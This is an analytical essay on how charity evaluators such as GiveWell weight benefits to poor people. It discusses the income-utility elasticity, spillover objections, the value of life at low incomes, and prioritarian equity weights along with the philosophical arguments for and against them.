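Ligon and Woolley (2022), in *GiveWell’s Moral Weights Underweight the Value of Transfers to the Poor*, examined household spending in 40 categories, using data from a trial of GiveDirectly's cash transfers in Kenya. Poorer households spend a larger share of their budgets on food, and spending on mobile-phone airtime rises about twice as fast with income as spending on root vegetables does. These patterns are inconsistent with well-being depending only on the logarithm of total consumption, adjusted by a single price index, because rich and poor households facing the same prices would then spend the same share of their budgets on each good.

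From these patterns, Ligon and Woolley estimated each household's marginal utility of spending, λ (lambda), which is the well-being gained from one more unit of money. They measured the benefit of cash by how far it lowered λ. The transfers raised consumption by about 18 per cent but raised −log λ by about 47 per cent, so Ligon and Woolley concluded that cash is worth 2.6 times GiveWell's figure. A programme that GiveWell rated at 10 times cash would fall to 3.8 times if it did not raise the incomes of the very poor. They state that the estimate is purely utilitarian, with no prioritarian preference or aversion to inequality.

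The spending data are good evidence against a single measure of real consumption, but they don't establish the figure of 2.6. Ligon and Woolley acknowledge in a footnote that many versions of λ fit the same purchases and that they chose the simplest. Hammitt's objection applies here too, because another version of λ could make the 47 per cent larger or smaller without changing any predicted purchase.

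Using −log λ as the measure of benefit is also a problem, because it equals well-being only under log-income utility. With the isoelastic function, λ is c^(−η), so −log λ is η × ln c. Doubling consumption would then add the same amount at every income, as in GiveWell's model, but that amount would be η times as large. The multiplier of 2.6 may therefore be partly a change of scale, which would not be evidence about how cash compares with saving a life.

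GiveWell later roughly tripled its estimate for cash, but for other reasons. It cites new evidence that infant deaths fell in households that received $1,000, and that these households' spending benefited neighbours who received nothing. GiveDirectly (2024) noted that the change had not altered GiveWell's list of top charities or its funding recommendations.

### Berger's objection from spillovers

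Berger's main argument against a higher η is that it makes the results too sensitive to whatever the model leaves out. Britain, for example, has an income of about $40,000 per head and until recently gave 0.7 per cent of its income as foreign aid. Suppose this aid does as much good as giving cash to people on $400 a year. With η = 1.5, a dollar is worth 1,000 times as much to them as to the average Briton.

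If British income falls by 1 per cent, each person loses $400. About $397 of this would have gone to domestic uses and $2.80 to aid. The lost aid is worth as much as $2,800 to the average Briton, about seven times the domestic loss. An analyst who left out aid would count only an eighth of the damage. That analyst would also accept the $400 loss to get just over 40 cents to people on $400 a year, even though those people would lose $2.80 in aid.

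| η | Value of a dollar at $400, relative to $40,000 | Value of the lost aid | Lost aid relative to the rest of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | $280 | 0.7 |
| 1.5 | 1,000 | $2,800 | 7 |
| 2 | 10,000 | $28,000 | 70 |

Under log-income utility, the omitted aid is still worth 70 per cent of what the analyst counted. The error stays within a factor of two, but with a higher η it can grow without limit.

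Tadepalli replied that effects on poor countries should dominate such decisions. He would judge American tariffs, for example, mainly by their effect on exporters in low-income countries. He added that analysts could still use a high η for policies that affect only poor countries. Berger answered that aid is one channel among many, including trade, research and migration, and that he doubted anyone could model them all. Even within a poor country, he said, richer people's spending and taxes affect poorer people. Tadepalli accepted that this was a good enough reason to prefer log-income utility. He still thought an η above 1 was more likely to be true, but agreed that using it would lead to worse advice.

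Berger's argument seems strong for comparisons between rich and poor countries, but it is about errors in the rest of the model and is not evidence of how much a dollar improves a life. The errors also shrink as incomes get closer. If one group is only twice as rich as another, moving from η = 1 to η = 1.5 raises the relative value of the poorer group's dollar from 2 to 2.8, so an omitted spillover is much less likely to determine the result. The case for a steeper curve is therefore better when GiveWell compares Malawi with Kenya than when Open Philanthropy compares Malawi with the United States.

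### The value of saving a poor person's life

The other objection is that a steeper curve can make poor people's lives seem less worth saving. If a year of life is worth the well-being it contains, and well-being depends on income, then a year at a low income is worth less, and a higher η widens the gap.

Suppose someone on $50,000 values a year of life at four times annual income, the top of the range of 2.5 to 4 that Open Philanthropy reports for rich countries. On a scale where a 1 per cent rise in that person's income is worth 0.01, the year is worth 4 units. Under log-income utility, a tenfold fall in income lowers the value of a year by ln 10, or 2.3 units, so a year at $5,000 is worth 1.7. With η = 1.5, the same fall lowers it by 4.3 units, so a year at $5,000 has negative value. Under log utility, the value of a year doesn't reach zero until income falls to about $900.

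Neither Berger nor Tadepalli accepts that conclusion. Tadepalli proposed adding a constant to everyone's well-being for simply being alive. This would leave utility weights unchanged, as moving the zero of well-being would. If the constant were large enough, a year of life would be worth nearly the same at every income.

But the constant also changes how much income people should be willing to give up for a longer life. For a year at $500 to be worth 90 per cent of a year at $50,000 with η = 1.5, the richer person would have to value a year of life at about 180 times annual income, and the poorer person at about 16 times. Both figures are far above what the studies and surveys suggest. Log-income utility has the same problem, with a figure of 46 times for the richer person. Berger added that a large constant would mainly shift money from raising incomes to saving lives. Tadepalli felt that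 low valuations of life in poor countries shouldn't be respected, but said he couldn't defend that intuition.

Nico suggested starting instead from the number of income doublings that people would trade for a year of life. If that number is the same at all incomes, and a higher η makes doublings less valuable to the rich, a year of life is also worth less to the rich. This reverses the objection. Tadepalli replied that if a year of life gives everyone the same well-being, a constant number of doublings is evidence that η is 1.

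In practice, GiveWell and Open Philanthropy avoid the problem by setting the value of a life separately from the income curve and keeping it the same at every income. If GiveWell adopted η = 1.59 throughout, it would still have to choose the income at which doubling consumption is worth 1 unit and saving a five-year-old's life is worth 134. If it chose $300, roughly the yearly consumption of the people IDinsight surveyed in 2019, a doubling for someone on $1,000 would be worth 0.49 units. If it chose $1,000, a doubling for someone on $300 would be worth 2.03 units. GiveWell says that doubling the value it places on consumption could lift some income programmes above its funding threshold, so this choice could matter as much as η.

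## Whether charity evaluators should add a priority weight

GiveWell and Open Philanthropy treat doubling a person's income as equally good whatever the person earned before. A priority transform would make a doubling count for more when the person is poorer. A higher η would do the same, and the two can be hard to tell apart in practice.

### What the weight would change

Suppose one charity doubles the income of someone on $400 a year and another doubles the income of someone on $800. If well-being is u = ln(c/100), where c is annual income in dollars, each charity adds 0.69 units, so the two gains count equally under log-income utility. A priority transform with γ = 1 takes the logarithm of well-being. The poorer person's well-being rises by half, from 1.39 to 2.08, and the richer person's rises by a third, from 2.08 to 2.77. The poorer person's gain therefore counts 1.41 times as much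 as the richer person's, since ln(3/2)/ln(4/3) = 1.41.

A utilitarian who sets η at 1.5 and gives no priority to anyone gets the same answer. The value of a doubling is then proportional to c^(−0.5), so the ratio is again √2, or about 1.41. Two evaluators could therefore publish identical rankings, one because poorer people gain more well-being from a doubling and the other because it gives their gains more weight. The two methods give different answers only when the income gap is wide.

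| Incomes compared | Log income with γ = 1 | η = 1.5, no priority |
|---|---|---|
| $400 and $500 | 1.13 | 1.12 |
| $400 and $800 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| $400 and $4,000 | 2.4 | 3.2 |
| $400 and $40,000 | 3.7 | 10 |

The close match at low incomes depends on setting zero well-being at an income of $100. If it were set at $250, the priority weight would favour the person on $400 over the person on $800 by 1.94.

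The weight would seldom reorder charities whose recipients are about equally poor. If one charity serves people on $400 and another serves people on $500, γ = 1 reverses their order only when the second leads by less than 13 per cent without the weight. GiveWell's estimate for cash transfers roughly tripled after new evidence, so a 13 per cent lead is too small to rely on. The weight matters more for work that benefits rich countries. Medical research that helps people on $40,000 might score twice as well under log-income utility as a programme for people on $400, but γ = 1 would rank it lower. Berger's objection applies here too, since the weight would multiply any benefit to poor people that the analyst had left out.

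### Weights for low- and middle-income countries

In *From Benefit–Cost Analysis to Social Welfare*, Ferranna, Hammitt and Robinson calculate equity weights for countries at each level of income. They set η at 1.5 and give results for γ at 1 and 2, leaving the choice between them to decision-makers. They measure lifetime well-being as the number of healthy years multiplied by the well-being from a year's income, which is zero at an income of $1 a day. The weight on a dollar is the utility weight times a priority factor based on lifetime well-being, and equals 1 for a median person in a country at the same income level.

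In a typical low-income country, a dollar to someone in the poorest fifth has a utility weight of 3.4. Priority at γ = 1 raises this to 7.2 if the person is under 20. In a typical high-income country, it raises the weight only from 3.3 to 3.7. The increase is larger in the low-income country because the poorest fifth there live on about $630 a year, not far above the $365 at which well-being is set to zero, so on this measure they have roughly half the well-being of the median person. The poorest fifth in the high-income country have nearly as much well-being as the median person there.

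These weights compare people within one country, and Ferranna and colleagues note that a global analysis would need a common reference person. On their figures for income and healthy life expectancy, a dollar to a newborn in the poorest fifth of the low-income country would be worth about 180 times as much as a dollar to a newborn in the poorest fifth of the high-income country. Adding a priority weight with γ = 1 would raise that ratio to about 780.

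The table applies the weights to four hypothetical policies in a low-income country of 30 million people. Each policy costs $100 million and saves 300 young people. Net benefits are in millions of dollars.

| Policy | Lives saved | Who pays | Unweighted | Utility weight | Priority, ex ante (γ = 1) | Priority, ex post (γ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Equally across income groups | Everyone equally | 67.8 | −8.9 | −43.6 | 453.9 |
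| B | Equally across income groups | In proportion to income | 67.8 | 51.0 | 70.8 | 489.5 |
| C | Mostly among the poor | Everyone equally | 17.1 | 9.5 | 10.1 | 614.6 |
| D | Mostly among the poor | In proportion to income | 17.1 | 69.4 | 124.5 | 650.2 |

The unweighted analysis ranks A and B highest because it values lives in proportion to income. Utility weights alone put D first and turn A into a net loss. Ex ante priority, which is based on the lifetime well-being a person can expect, leaves that order unchanged. Ex post priority, which is based on the lifetime well-being a person would actually have had without the policy, moves C ahead of B. GiveWell already values a life equally at every income, so it has less need for utility weights, which account for most of the change in results here.

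The ex post weights qualify the conclusion about charities with equally poor recipients. For the poorest fifth in a low-income country, a dollar's worth of benefit has an ex post weight of 21.9 if the person would die before 20, but 2.7 if the person would die between 20 and 64. Even if two charities served the same villages, these weights would strongly favour the one that saves young children. As with lifetime health, the weight is so large because a child who dies young has a lifetime well-being close to zero.

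### The case for priority

Parfit's view gives priority to the badly off even when they are harder to help. Suppose a charity could provide either 10 units of well-being to people who live comfortably or 9 units to destitute people in remote places that are expensive to reach. A utilitarian has to choose to help the people who live comfortably, because the total benefit is larger.

Parfit also thought that priority gave a more secure reason for redistribution than diminishing marginal utility, which is an empirical generalisation with exceptions. When better-off people would gain more from a resource, utilitarians should give it to them. The claim that a benefit matters more when it goes to someone worse off is moral, so it has no such exceptions.

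Priority also applies to people who have nothing to do with each other, which suits a charity that compares countries. Parfit imagined a world divided into two halves, each unaware of the other. In one state, half the people are at 100 and half at 200. In the other, everyone is at 140. Some people prefer the second state although its total is lower. Priority for the people at 100 can explain this preference, but concern about envy or social division can't, because the halves never meet. The priority has to be fairly strong, since the unequal state still ranks narrowly higher at γ = 1, while the equal one ranks higher at γ = 2. Parfit accepted that the view doesn't determine how much priority to give, and that people must use their judgement.

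The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents a more formal argument. Suppose a ranking of outcomes depends only on people's well-being, treats everyone impartially, and always favours a change that helps someone and harms nobody. It also ignores the well-being of unaffected people, and tiny changes in well-being never overturn a clear preference. Such a ranking must be prioritarian if it also counts any lossless transfer of well-being to a worse-off person as an improvement, provided the transfer narrows the gap. Utilitarians accept every condition except the last, because these transfers leave total well-being unchanged. The argument is only as convincing as the transfer condition, which people who reject priority will probably reject too.

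### Choices under risk

Suppose everyone in a village can have either a well-being of 60 for certain or an even chance of 25 or 100. The gamble gives each villager a higher expected well-being, 62.5. But under a square-root transform, equivalent to γ = 0.5, the certain option scores √60, or about 7.75, and the gamble averages only 7.5. A prioritarian who maximises the expected score would therefore refuse the gamble on the villagers' behalf, even if the village had only one inhabitant.

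Otsuka and Voorhoeve (2009), in *Why it matters that some are worse off than others*, based an objection on one-person cases like this. Otsuka, in *Prioritarianism and the Measure of Utility*, develops it with a variant of Nagel's example in which the parent has only one child. The child is equally likely to stay healthy or become disabled, and the parent must choose between the suburb and the city before finding out which. On Parfit's figures, the child's expected well-being is 17 in the suburb and 15 in the city. Yet the prioritarian case for the city is as strong as it was with two children, because the sum uses the same four numbers, each multiplied by a half.

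Otsuka and Voorhoeve think the priority weight should be smaller for one child with two possible futures than for two children. If there are two children, moving to the suburb benefits one at the expense of the other, who is worse off and can object. If there is only one, no other child has a competing claim, though someone might still want to protect that child against the worse future.

Parfit later replied that prioritarians could give weight to people's prospects as well as to how their lives turn out. This weakens the case for the city, because the single child has better prospects in the suburb. Otsuka objects that the revised view still requires the parent to choose the city when the suburb's advantage is slight. He argues that the parent may instead do what is best for the child in expectation, since that is what the child would rationally want.

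Ord (2015) argues in *A New Counterexample to Prioritarianism* that prioritarianism can recommend acts that increase inequality, reduce total well-being and make everyone worse off in expectation. In a two-person example with Ord's figures, a coin toss determines whether both people have a well-being of 4 or both have 100 without the act. With it, one person has 36 and the other 49, with equal chances of being in either position. The act lowers each person's expected well-being from 52 to 42.5 and creates inequality where there would have been none. But it scores higher under the square-root transform, at 6 + 7 = 13 against an average of 12 without the act.

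A prioritarian can defend the act by saying that it rules out the outcome in which both people are at 4. The act lowers the expected total, but if the toss would have gone badly, it raises the total from 8 to 85. Still, the act amounts to insurance that lowers each person's expected well-being by 9.5 units, and neither would choose it if they wanted the highest expected well-being.

Prioritarians can avoid both the village case and Ord's by applying the transform to each person's expected well-being, as the ex ante weights do. Ferranna and colleagues point out that this approach can produce inconsistent choices over time and can violate stochastic dominance, which rules out choosing a gamble if every possible result is worse than an alternative that is certain. Suppose two people can each have a well-being of 49 for certain, or toss a coin that gives one of them 100 and the other nothing.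 Each person's expected well-being from the toss is 50, so the toss has the higher ex ante score, 14.14 against 14. But the result scores 10 whichever way the coin lands, so an evaluator who chose the toss would want to reverse the choice as soon as it landed.

Each version has a drawback, which follows from a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. If individuals and society both rank gambles by expected utility, and society is indifferent between two gambles whenever every individual is, then society must rank gambles by a weighted sum of individual utilities. This rules out a concave transform of those utilities. Ex post prioritarians therefore have to overrule people who all agree, while ex ante prioritarians have to drop the assumption that society ranks gambles by expected utility.

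### What a unit of well-being is

The utilities in Harsanyi's theorem come from people's choices among gambles and may not measure well-being. If the villagers would all choose the certain 60 for themselves, their utility could be the square root of their well-being. Adding up their utilities would then give the prioritarian's ranking without overruling anyone's choice. But the square root would reflect the villagers' caution about risk rather than any moral priority for the worse off.

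*Antiprioritarianism* (Greaves 2015) distinguishes two theories called prioritarianism. "Primitivist" prioritarianism treats the quantity of well-being as a basic notion that needs no definition in terms of choice. "Technical" prioritarianism measures well-being by the utility that represents choices among gambles. Greaves argues that the intuition in favour of the worse off does not support the technical theory. This seems right, because the intuition concerns benefits of the same size, and two gains that are equal on a scale built from gambles may not be the same size in the ordinary sense.

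The primitivist theory keeps the intuition but requires a way to tell when two benefits are equal. With γ = 1, the score for an income in the opening comparison is ln(ln(c/100)). A utilitarian who believed that well-being followed that formula would rank all outcomes without risk exactly as the prioritarian does. The two disagree only if there is a separate fact about whether doubling a $400 income adds as much well-being as doubling an $800 income.

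For a charity evaluator, this may be a more serious problem than the puzzles about risk. No evaluator can measure well-being accurately enough to distinguish γ = 1 from η = 1.5 at the incomes of most recipients. Hammitt suggests that analysts could instead judge directly how much extra income matters at each level, without separating its effect on well-being from the priority given to worse-off people. They would no longer have an explanation for the weight, but the ranking might not change.

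### Giving What We Can's reasons for leaving equity out

Giving What We Can's *Is Charity About Helping the Poorest?* (2016) gives three reasons for adding up benefits without equity weights. The calculation is simpler. It is also less controversial, because egalitarians care about total benefits too, and donors can add their own weights more easily than they can remove someone else's. Finally, weights usually wouldn't change the answer, because the worst off are usually the easiest to help.

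Donors can add their own weights only if the evaluator reports how poor and how old the recipients are. The claim that the answer is usually the same holds up well for comparisons between poor and rich countries, but less well for a choice between saving children and treating conditions that rarely kill. Giving What We Can itself rated the Against Malaria Foundation above deworming charities on equity, because people who die of malaria lose 65 years of life on average.

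It proposed using equity to choose between charities whose cost-effectiveness is close, following a 2014 World Health Organization report. That report sorts health programmes into priority classes by cost-effectiveness, with overlapping boundaries, and considers who is worse off only for programmes in the overlaps. The method needs no value for γ, but a programme just outside an overlap gets no credit for helping the worst off.

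### The debate over weighting by life expectancy

Effective altruists have debated online a proposal to weight QALYs by average life expectancy where the recipient lives. Its example compares 9 QALYs for someone in Nigeria, where life expectancy is given as 55, with 10 QALYs for someone in Britain, where it is given as 81, at the same cost. The formula multiplies cost-effectiveness by life expectancy and divides by 100. If cost-effectiveness means QALYs per dollar, this changes 9 and 10 to 4.95 and 8.1, which favours the person in Britain even more. The formula favours the worse off only if cost-effectiveness means cost per QALY, so that a lower figure is better. It then gives a Nigerian QALY 81/55, or 1.47, times the weight of a British one, as the Atkinson function would with ε = 1.

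One critic objected that QALYs already take account of equity, because a dollar usually buys more health for people who have less of it. The critic would rather spend a dollar on a typical Nigerian's health than on a typical Briton's, but was indifferent about who got a QALY. This is the utilitarian position, and it doesn't show that a priority weight double counts, because a QALY's cost is separate from how much it matters. An evaluator who raised η out of special concern for the poor and then added γ would be double counting, as with an η taken from tax schedules. This is true whether the weights apply to groups or to individuals.

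Critics also questioned the use of surveys. One argued that even if most people favour the worse off, that is a fact about psychology and doesn't settle what is right. Another pointed out that the British public also supports spending far more to save a Briton than to save a foreigner, so an evaluator who followed public opinion consistently would send less money to Nigeria. An evaluator could reasonably use only the public's views about strangers, but would need a moral argument for ignoring its other views. The objection applies to any weight based on surveys, including some of GiveWell's existing moral weights.

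Another objection applies only to group weights. If a sick person moves from a poor district to a richer one, the formula gives their treatment a lower weight, even though they are just as sick and just as expensive to treat as before. People may also disagree about where to draw group boundaries, and whether a gap between men and women should count in the same way as a gap between ethnic groups. Hammitt reports a related result from Sher (2024) that basing weights on whatever attributes seem relevant can produce circular rankings of policies, unless the weights all derive from one suitable social welfare function.

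An individual weight changes only when the person's own prospects change, so moving house alone does not affect it. But analysts often have to estimate those prospects from group averages. Individual weights also bring back the problem of values near zero. A critic noted that a newborn with minutes to live could count hundreds of thousands of times as much as an adult.

The broadest objection is that counting every QALY equally is a neutral rule, like one person, one vote, and that abandoning it would encourage every group to lobby for a higher weight. The World Health Organization used to weight years of life by age, but stopped in 2010 after critics said that this devalued less productive people. The proposal's author replied that adopting one weight doesn't commit anyone to others. That is true, but it could still increase political pressure to adopt them. This worry is greatest for group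 weights, which name the people who benefit. A single transform applied to everyone is also a neutral rule, and harder to manipulate, but people could still argue over γ, the zero and any cap.
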